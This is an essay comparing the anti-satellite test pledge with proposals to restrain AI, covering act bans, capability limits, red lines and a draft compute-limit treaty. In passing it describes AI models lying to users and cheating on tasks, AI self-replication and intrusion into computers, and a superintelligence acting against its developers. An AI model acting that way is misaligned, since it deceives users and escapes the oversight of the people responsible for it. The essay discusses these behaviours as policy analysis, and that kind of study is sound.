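# Anti-satellite test restraint as a model for restraining dangerous AI capabilities

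## What the anti-satellite test pledge forbids and why it is compared with AI

In a destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite test, a missile launched from the Earth's surface or from an aircraft destroys a satellite, leaving debris in orbit. Four states have carried out such tests: the United States, Russia, China and India. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct any more, and about three dozen states have since made the same pledge. The pledge forbids only the destructive test, so a state that has made it may still own the missile, improve it and fire it without destroying a satellite. This narrow scope makes the pledge an interesting comparison for artificial intelligence (AI). The AI abilities that worry governments are often the same ones that people want for ordinary work, so a rule against one harmful act looks easier to agree on than a rule against the technology.

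### What a test leaves behind

The missile usually carries a kill vehicle, a small guided craft that separates from the rocket, homes in on the target and destroys it by the force of the collision. The four states aimed at their own dead or obsolete satellites, according to *Ready for lift-off?* (2022), an article in the Canadian disarmament magazine The Ploughshares Monitor. The fragments of a satellite destroyed this way keep circling the Earth at several kilometres a second, and nobody has a way to collect them.

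How long debris stays in orbit depends mainly on altitude. In low orbits, traces of the atmosphere slow the fragments until they fall and burn up, but several hundred kilometres higher this takes decades. In January 2007 a Chinese missile hit its target at about 865 kilometres and produced more than 3,500 pieces large enough to track from the ground, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026). More than 2,500 of them were still in orbit eighteen years later, according to *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (DA-ASAT means direct-ascent anti-satellite), a briefing from Secure World Foundation, a US group that works on the sustainable use of space. The United States left about 175 trackable pieces when it destroyed a failed reconnaissance satellite in 2008. India's 2019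 test produced hundreds, but only one trackable piece remained three years later, according to Panda and Silverstein's *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift* (2022). Russia's November 2021 test, against an old Soviet satellite, produced more than 1,500 pieces by US Space Command's count that day and more than 1,800 by later counts.

These figures exclude fragments too small to track. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that more than 1.2 million objects larger than one centimetre, from every source, are now in orbit, and warns that any of them could do catastrophic damage under the right circumstances.

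Anti-satellite tests by the four states have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit (Secure World Foundation, 2026). About 2,500 pieces remained from China's 2007 test, so that one test accounts for most of the anti-satellite debris now in orbit. The harm a test does varies enormously with where it happens, which helps explain how India could defend its own test as "responsible".

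The fragments endanger any spacecraft that crosses their path, whoever owns it. After the 2021 test, the seven people aboard the International Space Station took shelter in their capsules. Two of them were Russian, according to *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*, an article on the US news site SpacePolicyOnline. In June 2022 the station had to manoeuvre to avoid debris from the same test. The Russian foreign ministry maintained that the debris threatened nobody.

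### The wording of the 2022 pledge

Russia's test prompted the American pledge, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 18 April 2022 at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. The White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022) states that the United States "commits not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite ...". Harris called on other states to make similar commitments, so as to establish an international norm. The White House argued that less testing and less debris would serve American security and business in space.

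Almost every word of the pledge limits what it forbids. Because it covers only "testing", the United States could still develop the weapon and fire it in a conflict, as the Secure World Foundation explains. The word "destructive" also leaves out any flight that hits nothing. A state can fire the missile at an empty point in space or a simulated target and still learn much of what it wants to know about guidance and reach. Panda and Silverstein pointed this out two days after the announcement. Russia had already flown such tests before it hit a real satellite in 2021.

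The term "direct-ascent" excludes weapons already in orbit, called co-orbital weapons, such as a satellite that draws alongside another and rams it or shoots at it. The term "missile" excludes lasers, radio jamming and cyberattacks. The pledge doesn't restrict possession, so the United States kept all its interceptors.

The pledge is also weaker than the word "commits" suggests. It is a moratorium, meaning a voluntary and usually non-binding promise to stop doing something, which the promiser can withdraw. *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described it as a promise that any administration can drop. Congress went further in 1985, when it barred American tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from such tests. The next year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. After the 2022 pledge, Senator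 Dianne Feinstein and Representative Ted Lieu introduced resolutions of support, which lapsed when that Congress ended. No later bill to make the pledge binding has turned up in the congressional record.

### The UN vote and the states that joined

The United States took the idea to the United Nations the same year. On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), a resolution that called on all states "to commit not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests". Such resolutions are not binding. The Assembly called the commitment an "urgent, initial measure" and recognised in the preamble that other types of anti-satellite system might do similar damage to the space environment.

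The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, and another 20 members did not vote. The UN General Assembly's record lists the nine against as Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria. India, Laos, Madagascar, Pakistan, Serbia, Sri Lanka, Sudan, Togo and Zimbabwe abstained. Of the four states that had destroyed satellites in tests, only the United States, which proposed the resolution, voted for it.

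Shortly before the vote, The Ploughshares Monitor described two complaints from China and Russia. The first was that the moratorium was unfair. The United States had already shown that it could hit a satellite, so a ban on further tests would do little to restrict it but would hold back states that had not yet done so. China insisted that the Americans were not "giving anything up". The second complaint was that the moratorium was too narrow, because it lets states develop and even deploy the missiles and does not address weapons in orbit.

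Voting for the resolution does not commit a state to the pledge, and far fewer states have pledged than voted for it. Secure World Foundation's running list, *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023), included 38 pledging states in November 2024, roughly one for every four yes votes. The Lowy Institute still put the number at about three dozen in October 2026. Canada was the first to follow the United States, then New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Switzerland and Australia. Of the pledging states, only the United States had ever carried out such a test, so the others promised not to start rather than to stop.

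### Why the weapon is harder to ban than the test

A ban on anti-satellite missiles would still leave states with missile-defence interceptors, which can also destroy satellites. These are rockets designed to destroy incoming ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. A state that can build interceptors can also build anti-satellite missiles. The Federation of American Scientists explains that both weapons need the same rocket motors, guidance, navigation and control systems, and that the knowledge and factories behind them are largely identical.

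A missile that can carry a payload to a given maximum range can typically carry the same payload straight up to about half that distance, so an interceptor with a range of 2,000 kilometres could reach a height of roughly 1,000 kilometres. This follows from elementary ballistics. On a flat Earth without air, a projectile with launch speed *v* travels at most *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Launched straight up at the same speed, it rises *v*²/2*g*, which is half as far. The rule is approximate because the Earth's curvature and the weakening of gravity with height change both distances on long flights. A height of 1,000 kilometres takes in much of low Earth orbit, including the altitude of the Chinese test in 2007. Most early-warning satellites are in geostationary orbit, at 35,786 kilometres, which nearly all of today's interceptors cannot reach.

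Within that reach, a satellite can be an easier target than a ballistic missile. Its path is predictable and it can barely manoeuvre, so an attacker can work out the orbit in advance and choose when to strike. A ballistic missile may arrive at any time, among decoys that confuse the defender's radar. The attacker of a satellite does need good tracking data on objects in space.

In 2008 the United States destroyed a satellite with an SM-3, a missile-defence interceptor. According to Panda and Silverstein, it has not stated any intent since the Cold War to field a dedicated anti-satellite missile. Russia's Nudol and several Chinese systems also appear able to hit both missiles and satellites. A ban on anti-satellite missiles would therefore have to either cover missile-defence interceptors, which the states that have them do not want to give up, or depend on a rocket's declared purpose, which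 nobody can verify by inspection.

Weapons in orbit raise a similar difficulty. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, gives the example of a spacecraft with a robotic arm, which could remove debris or cripple a rival's satellite. Such technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both harmful and legitimate uses. China and Russia have long promoted a draft treaty against placing weapons in outer space. The United States objects, among other things, that the draft does not adequately define a "weapon in space".

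### Act bans and capability limits

The dispute is between act bans and capability limits. An act ban, such as the 2022 pledge, forbids one specified action and leaves the underlying technology legal. A capability limit restricts having, building or improving a technology, whether or not anyone uses it.

The best example of a capability limit comes from missile defence. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to keep a single missile-defence site with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, and not to develop, test or deploy systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Because interceptors can hit satellites, the treaty also partly limited anti-satellite weapons, though that was not its purpose. The United States withdrew in 2002, and no agreement restrains missile defence today. The draft treaty that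 China and Russia favour would also limit capabilities, since it would ban certain weapons from orbit. At the UN in July 2026, the United States restated its position that bans on technologies are unworkable and that voluntary rules of behaviour are better.

Banning a test can also slow a weapon's development if the builder needs the test to perfect it. The anti-satellite pledge has little of this effect, because satellites are such predictable targets that a state can gain confidence in its weapon by intercepting missiles and running simulations. The pledge is therefore almost entirely a ban on the act of testing, not on the capability.

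### The position in December 2026

The US pledge appears to stand. *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (Arms Control Association, 2026) described it in October 2026 without mentioning a withdrawal, and the Lowy Institute treated it as still in effect that month. There is little sign of US enthusiasm for it, though. The United States submitted seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space to a UN working group in July 2026, and the Lowy Institute found that none of them mentioned the pledge. The Trump administration does not seem to have reaffirmed it elsewhere either.

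No destructive direct-ascent test is publicly known to have taken place since Russia's in November 2021. An August 2026 review by the Federation of American Scientists lists that test as the latest, and Raju mentions no new one among the space-weapon developments of 2025. This nearly five-year gap is weaker evidence for the pledge than it looks, because eleven years passed between the American test of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019, when there was no pledge.

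A different kind of test made news in late 2026. Reuters reported that in October China had fired a projectile from an orbiting satellite to try to intercept a missile from Earth. On 5 December Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, confirmed that China had used a weapon from space. He said it had tried to mask the operation by launching a surface-to-air missile at the same time, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the missile from the ground was the target or only the cover. Nobody has said publicly whether the interception worked. Two of Reuters' sources said that the test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft, according to *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese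 Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026).

China never made the pledge, but the test would not have broken it, because the weapon was launched from orbit rather than by direct ascent and, by all accounts, destroyed no satellite. The United States could run a similar test without breaking the pledge. Its air force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed at the same forum that his country has tested weapons in space, but declined to say what kind. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers reports that China may also have a new direct-ascent interceptor. A ban on destructive tests would permit the interceptor itself even if China were party to the ban.

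### The comparison with AI

Writers on AI have so far said little about the anti-satellite case. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, mentions anti-satellite weapons in a report on how AI developers could support their claims with evidence that outsiders can check. It came out two years before the American pledge. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, mentions them while reviewing the history of arms control for lessons for military AI. Both works mention the weapons only in passing and don't develop the comparison.

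The comparison is worth developing because AI capabilities can be dual use. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can find flaws in software, a skill that can help a company repair its own programs or a criminal break into other people's. Limiting the capability, for instance with a ceiling on training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model), would hold the skill back from everyone. An act ban would instead forbid something specific that a developer or government does with a model or while building one.

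Whether a similar pledge could work for AI depends on how closely the act it forbids resembles destroying a satellite. Destroying a satellite is discrete, visible from outside, attributable, harmful to third parties as well as to the actor, and easy to forgo. These features made a rule against it easy to write and fairly easy to keep.

Negotiators can avoid most disputes over definitions because a destructive anti-satellite test is a discrete event. A missile either destroys something in orbit or it does not, and the destruction happens at an identifiable time. For this reason, the Lowy Institute's commentary identifies the test ban as the space rule best suited to become law. Much of what worries people about AI develops gradually, as each round of training makes a model somewhat better at a dangerous task, so it is less clear when an act has taken place.

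Destructive tests are visible, so parties to the pledge can verify whether the others are keeping it. Governments and commercial firms track objects in orbit and can detect a new cloud of fragments without inspecting any factories. US Space Command had its first count of the Russian debris within the day. By contrast, the Chinese test of October 2026 left no such cloud. The public heard about it a month later from anonymous sources and still does not know exactly what happened.

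The visibility of a destructive anti-satellite test matters more because the state responsible can be identified. The Federation of American Scientists regards the authorship of such tests as undisputed, whereas a state that jams a satellite or attacks its software may leave the victim unsure who did it. A state that conducts a destructive test knows in advance that it will be blamed.

Debris from a test can hit any country's spacecraft, so companies and states with no quarrel with the tester have grounds to object. By January 2025, 54 firms from 17 countries had signed a statement supporting the moratorium. The tester also has reason to hold back, because the debris can endanger its own people. A Russian test in 2021 endangered two Russian cosmonauts.

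The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had not destroyed a satellite for fourteen years, and Panda and Silverstein judged that the pledge largely codified American practice since 2008. Analysts who support the ban also tend to argue that destructive tests have little military value. This small sacrifice may be the hardest feature of the pledge to reproduce in AI, because developers badly want to do some of the things that cause most concern, such as setting a company's best model to work on building its successor.

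## The case for forbidding a dangerous act and leaving the technology alone

Governments that distrust each other rarely agree to give up a weapon, because each would have to trust the others to do the same or let foreign inspectors check. They may still agree not to use it in one particular way. The United States made its 2022 pledge without scrapping any interceptors, which supporters of act bans see as an advantage. For AI, the equivalent argument is that no government or company will give up its most capable models, but many might accept that certain things should never be done with them.

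### Behavioural arms control

In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, Kühn and Williams (2024) call this approach behavioural arms control. They define it as informal initiatives that reduce military risk by addressing the actions that can lead to escalation, rather than the capabilities.

Kühn and Williams start from the collapse of the older kind of arms control. From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, Washington and Moscow negotiated a dense network of agreements that limited their nuclear arms, and by 2023 almost none of it still worked. Kühn and Williams see no prospect of replacing it. There are now three major nuclear rivals instead of two, and China was never part of the old network. Partisan division in Congress has made it much harder for an American president to conclude a treaty. Many governments also believe that new technologies, including AI, will decide future wars, so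 they are unwilling to accept limits.

China matters most to the argument. Kühn and Williams cite scholars who think Beijing sees American offers of bilateral arms control as a way to weaken its nuclear deterrent. An offer that begins with verifiable limits on China's arsenal therefore fails. Yet China takes part in more than a dozen multilateral arms control regimes, so it doesn't reject restraint as such.

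A rule about behaviour can reduce the danger of war without reducing anyone's arsenal, because some wars could begin with a misunderstanding. For example, a large military exercise near a border can look like preparation for an attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set safety rules for encounters between their warships without limiting the size of either navy. China and Russia notify each other of missile launches, and Kühn and Williams suggest a similar arrangement between China and the United States.

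They want these initiatives to be informal, made through joint or unilateral declarations instead of treaties. Their precedent is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives at the end of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow each announced reductions in short-range nuclear weapons. This shows that informal promises can work between rivals, but it doesn't show that rules about behaviour are enough, because the two sides gave up weapons.

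Kühn and Williams also question who would decide what counts as responsible behaviour under their proposal. Informal rules constrain powerful states less than treaties do, and the United States and its allies have led most of the recent initiatives. These include the political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy that the United States issued in 2023, which almost 50 states had endorsed by the end of that year. Other governments may suspect that such rules mainly serve American interests, as China and Russia did when they voted against the anti-satellite resolution. China's vote is a poor sign for the approach, which was meant to be easier for China to accept.

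### Why some restraints last

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth studied the history of arms control, from ancient prohibitions on poison to modern treaties, to find what makes agreements succeed. Their study, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They count an agreement as a success if it restrains what states build, deploy or use, even if some states cheat. They argue that success depends on how desirable and how feasible the restraint is.

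The desirability of a ban depends on the balance between a weapon's military value and its "horribleness", meaning needless suffering, harm to civilians or a threat to political stability. Each state wants to keep a weapon for itself and stop its enemies from using it, so a ban appeals to a state only when stopping its enemies matters more to it. Military value usually matters most. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical weapons, but states have accepted far stricter limits on chemical weapons because nuclear weapons give their owners a decisive advantage.

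A ban can hold even when the weapon is useful. The mere threat of gas forces soldiers to wear masks that narrow their vision, hamper their breathing and spoil their aim. Most states have still given up chemical weapons, because they find the suffering too great and expect an enemy to retaliate in kind.

Whether a rule is feasible depends on four conditions. States must understand what it forbids, be able to obey it, and be able to check whether others are obeying it, and only a few states' agreement should be essential. Verification is the hardest of these conditions to meet for AI. Scharre and Lamberth discuss several ways to check compliance, from inspections to controls on computing hardware.

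The anti-satellite pledge does well on clarity, ease of compliance and verification, but it is weak on participation. Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that a ban is hard to call successful if most of the world joins but the states that make or use the weapon do not. Only one of the four states that have destroyed satellites in tests has made the pledge.

### Blinding lasers and the bombing of cities

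Scharre and Lamberth found that simple prohibitions last longer than complicated rules. Their examples include the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It forbids using or transferring lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not expressly forbid making or owning them, and it does not ban other military lasers, including "dazzlers", which blind a person temporarily. An army that obeys can still disable enemy soldiers with a laser, so it loses little. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is not obvious why blinding someone is worse than killing them, but the prohibition has held.

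In the early twentieth century, states tried to protect cities by restricting which targets aircraft could attack, without giving up the aircraft. The restraint survived the first months of the Second World War. Hitler at first did not order the bombing of British cities because he feared that Britain would bomb German ones. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake at night, Britain retaliated, and the restraint collapsed. The rule required a precision that bomber crews did not have, so the other side could not tell an accident from a deliberate breach.

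Both rules left a broad technology legal. The laser rule forbids one thing in all circumstances, whereas the bombing rule allowed bombing some targets but not others. States at war then bombed the prohibited targets too, and they similarly went beyond what was permitted in submarine attacks on merchant ships.

This finding does not wholly favour act bans. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that banning a weapon usually works better than regulating its use, and they suggest that a complete ban on bombers or submarines might have succeeded where the partial rules failed. A defender of the anti-satellite pledge can answer that the pledge is also a complete ban, though on an act rather than a weapon. It makes no exception for low-altitude tests such as India's in 2019, so states do not have to argue over how low is low enough. The lesson for drafters is to choose an act that nobody ever needs to perform.

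Complicated agreements have sometimes worked too. The treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles had long, detailed rules, but only two parties had to agree to them, and they applied in peacetime, when the temptation to cheat was weaker.

Legal status has made little or no difference to whether an agreement succeeds. States broke binding treaties when they used poison gas in the First World War and bombed undefended cities in the Second. But they have largely kept to the Australia Group, an informal arrangement from 1985 that restricts exports of the technology for making chemical and biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states keep their word mainly because they fear that others will respond in kind if they break it. They also cite tacit American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons, but this is a weaker example because the Soviet Union tested weapons against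 its own satellites into the early 1980s and the United States destroyed one of its satellites in a test in 1985.

This kind of historical comparison can't establish how states would have behaved without the rules. A ban on a weapon that states had little interest in will look like a success whether or not it changed anything.

### The dispute over rules for space

UN negotiations on space weapons give some support to the claim that limits on technology are harder to agree on. Diplomats have discussed the prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS) for more than forty years and are still debating questions from the 1980s, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's report *A Results-Oriented and Form-Flexible Approach to PAROS* (2025). The questions include how to define the key terms and whether anyone could verify the treaty that China and Russia propose.

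Rules of behaviour have also been hard to negotiate. A UN working group met in 2022 to propose norms of responsible behaviour in space but could not agree on a report, Secure World Foundation notes. States could still act without agreement, however. The United States made its pledge alone and other governments joined when they chose, whereas no state can bring a treaty limiting everyone's weapons into effect by itself.

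The American government favors voluntary rules as a matter of policy. In June 2025 it called on all states to refrain from destructive anti-satellite missile tests. That October the United States (2025) urged the General Assembly's disarmament committee to move beyond "the narrow focus in the UN on legally-binding measures" against placing weapons in space. It repeated this position in the current UN working group in July 2026, calling bans on technologies unworkable. The position suits American interests, because a ban on technology might cover the country's large stock of interceptors.

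China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, rejected this approach on 21 October 2026. He told the same committee that voluntary rules had proved unable to stop the weaponisation of space, according to *中国裁军大使呼吁防止外空军备竞赛和武器化* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He cited the United States' admission that it has weapons in orbit, and accused unnamed states of "selective arms control" for tolerating such weapons while promoting other rules. The pledge does not cover weapons in orbit, including the one China tested that month.

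### Why AI may have to be restrained by application

The case for banning a dangerous act and not the technology is arguably stronger for AI than for missiles. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, because it is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. A promise to keep AI out of war would resemble a promise in the late nineteenth century to keep industry out of war. Nobody could have drawn a clear line on whether armies could move troops on civilian railways or make weapons in civilian factories, and no government would have kept to one.

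However, states of that period did try to restrict particular industrial products, including submarines, exploding bullets and poison gas. Governments could define a submarine and did not have to stop civilians from using engines, so the efforts that failed did so for other reasons. Scharre and Lamberth infer that states might likewise agree to limit specific military uses of AI while the technology spreads.

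Scharre and Lamberth conclude that rules for a new technology are more likely to last if they concern a weapon's intended effect than if they depend on technical details that may change. The 1899 Hague Declarations, for example, prohibited projectiles that spread poison gas, but the text did not cover Germany's release of gas from canisters in the First World War. A ceiling on training compute depends on such a detail. A rule against using AI to attack a power grid would still make sense if developers found a completely different way to build models.

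AI's generality also creates a problem for this view. Because so many people can obtain the technology, a rule about its use needs the cooperation of far more parties than the handful of states that can destroy a satellite. Scharre and Lamberth wrote about armed forces, which answer to governments, but the rule would also have to restrain criminals with capable models, who have not agreed to it.

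### Red lines for AI

The closest AI equivalents of the pledge are red lines, which are proposed absolute bans on particular uses or behaviours of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for red lines on the behaviour of AI systems in a March 2025 article for the World Economic Forum, written with several co-authors. His examples include rules that an AI system must not copy itself without permission or break into other computers. Such acts are easy to describe, and most people would agree that they are unacceptable, so governments could forbid them without first agreeing on what makes an AI system safe in general.

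In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and dozens of organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. It suggested prohibiting acts such as giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons and using AI to impersonate people deceptively.

A ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons closely resembles the anti-satellite pledge, because it forbids governments one act and lets them use AI for everything else. The American and Chinese presidents came close to such a rule in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The act is discrete, and governments give up little by refusing it. But it is much harder to see than the destruction of a satellite, and Scharre and Lamberth note that an adversary probably could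 not observe how a state uses AI in nuclear command.

Rules about what an AI system does are further from the pledge. A government can decide not to fire a missile, but a developer can't just decide that its model will never copy itself. It has to train the model not to, control the computers it runs on, or avoid building a model that can do it. Some red lines require the last option. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be *able* to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. That rule is a capability limit, because it restricts what developers may build. Its supporters call it a red line, so that term covers both bans on acts and limits on capabilities.

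Some governments already ban specific acts involving AI. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited practices such as inferring the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Emotion-recognition software remains legal for other purposes. Regulators can fine companies that break these rules, but rival governments cannot regulate or fine each other.

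### From a moratorium to a treaty

One objection is that a state can withdraw a moratorium when it becomes inconvenient, which is when the rule matters most. Supporters reply that such promises have come before treaties. Global Affairs Canada (2025) gives the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which codified norms that states had already accepted. The General Assembly had called on states in 1963 not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, and the treaty made that a legal obligation.

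Canada is exploring the same route for anti-satellite tests. In July 2026 Curtis Schmeichel, a lawyer at its foreign ministry, presented a working paper in Geneva on turning the norm into an international agreement, according to VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026). He compared it with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In both cases, states had seen the damage that tests cause and could observe a breach from a distance. The negotiators of the 1963 treaty had wanted to ban every nuclear test, but because of mistrust and the difficulty of verification they settled for a partial ban that left underground tests legal.

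The nuclear history is less reassuring than this comparison suggests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. The moratorium may have made a treaty easier to imagine, but the treaty came two years after testing resumed, when the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments. A later round of moratoria preceded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

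The nuclear moratorium of 1958 also had the advantage of including every state that had tested a nuclear weapon by then, and the same governments were negotiating the treaty. Russia, China and India have stayed outside the anti-satellite pledge, so a treaty among its present members would bind only the United States and states that have never carried out a test. An AI moratorium would face the same problem if the countries and companies with the most capable models did not join.

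## The case for limiting the capability itself

Several of the states that declined to support the anti-satellite resolution in 2022 complained that it forbade too little. They wanted a treaty on weapons in space, not a rule about one kind of test. Some AI researchers similarly object that rules against harmful acts leave companies free to build systems that could do the harm. With the most dangerous systems, building one may be the decisive step.

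### The objections to a test ban in space

The General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the resolution on 1 November 2022. Sri Lanka, which has no anti-satellite weapons, abstained because the text did not cover "production, research and development and use", according to the verbatim record, the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2022). Cuba voted against the resolution, objecting that the commitment had no legal force, covered only tests that create debris, and did not ban the use or threat of force in space. India, which had destroyed a satellite three years earlier, abstained because it wanted a binding and verifiable agreement on all threats in space.

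The history of these weapons supports Sri Lanka's complaint. Project Ploughshares' *What kinetic ASAT testing tells us about space security governance* lists about 75 anti-satellite tests, including tests of weapons in orbit, of which only 17 hit a target. The others failed or were flights that destroyed nothing, which the pledge permits. Analysts believe Russia flew its Nudol missile at least ten times in about a decade without hitting anything. A state that has made the pledge could develop a missile in the same way.

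Russia's delegate argued that only a comprehensive and legally binding agreement could prevent an arms race. He was explaining his country's vote on a companion decision, a British proposal for norms of responsible behaviour in space, rather than its vote on the test resolution. He said the British proposal drew attention to secondary topics, entrenched rules that favour Western states, and would "essentially legitimize" the use of force in space. China's military newspaper, *PLA Daily*, attacked the American campaign against tests more directly. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's military blasts US call to ban anti-satellite missile tests*, the *PLA Daily* commentary claimed that Washington had other ways to bring down satellites and wanted to lock in its advantage over its rivals.

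In May 2025 Russia and China issued a joint statement that, according to the Lowy Institute, presents Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile-defence plan, as the threat their proposed treaty would stop. The two governments have a point, because the plan includes interceptors in orbit, and no rule about missile tests from the ground would restrain those.

But their own proposal has a similar gap. The latest draft treaty, from 2014, would ban weapons in orbit and the use of force against other countries' satellites. Project Ploughshares points out that the draft would not stop a state from developing ground-based anti-satellite weapons or testing them on its own satellites. It would have allowed both China's 2007 test and Russia's 2021 test. The Lowy Institute's commentary concludes that each side offers a binding rule only where it gives up little that it values.

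Russia also persuaded few governments that norms of behaviour serve the West. The committee adopted the British proposal by 165 votes to 7. An American official told Breaking Defense, a US news site, that the test resolution had strong support from developing countries that are often sceptical of American proposals.

New Zealand, like Russia, has argued that a narrow rule legitimises whatever it leaves out. It objected to a Russian resolution that asked states not to be the first to place weapons in space, because this might imply that a second state could. Neither text grants such permission. The more serious objection is that a government can fully comply with a narrow rule and still prepare to do the greater harm.

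### Why a rule against the act may come too late

The AI version of the argument mainly concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such system exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned of this danger.

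Their argument begins with how developers make AI. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can reliably give a model a chosen goal or predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. A superintelligent system might therefore act against its developer's wishes. It might kill people to prevent them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. A government's promise not to use the system for harm would offer no protection against this, because the promise would not bind the system.

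When a state destroys a satellite, other governments can condemn it and try to prevent the next test. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has also survived failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built nuclear weapons, but the treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement on superintelligence could not survive even one such failure, because there might be nobody left who is able to respond.

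If so, a rule that applies only once a system does something harmful comes too late. Punishment cannot deter a system that has already disabled those who would punish it. A threat to punish the developer might still work beforehand, but only if the developer knows what it is building. Nobody destroys a satellite by accident, but a company could train a dangerous model without realising it, because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues note that the ban on blinding lasers, unlike their draft, does not try to stop anyone from making such a weapon by accident.

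Governments also have a practical reason to act before training. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder to monitor. Open-weight models add to the difficulty because developers cannot recall downloaded copies.

The argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues don't fully defend their view that developers will fail to make superintelligence safe in time. They cite models that lie to users and cheat on tasks, which shows that today's training methods are unreliable but not that a superintelligence would destroy humanity. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey measured opinion rather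 than the risk itself. But the argument does not require certainty, because even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify very burdensome precautions.

The argument is weaker for lesser dangers. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks, engineered pandemics or wars, though these could be terrible. Governments could then learn from the first disaster and tighten the rules, which they could not do after extinction.

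### A draft agreement on computing, chips and research

Scher and colleagues have drafted a complete agreement of fifteen articles. Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

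The draft's main limits are on training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit its code and data in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.

The limit is lower for further training of existing models, at 10²³ operations. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Anyone can download many of these models, so an agreement could not stop people from using them, but it could prevent large improvements to them.

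The main ceiling is below the amount of computing some developers used in 2024. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need. They note that arms control has set limits below existing levels before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

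The draft limits training compute because governments can measure it, although Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit on what models can do. To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each party would move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, into registered facilities that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

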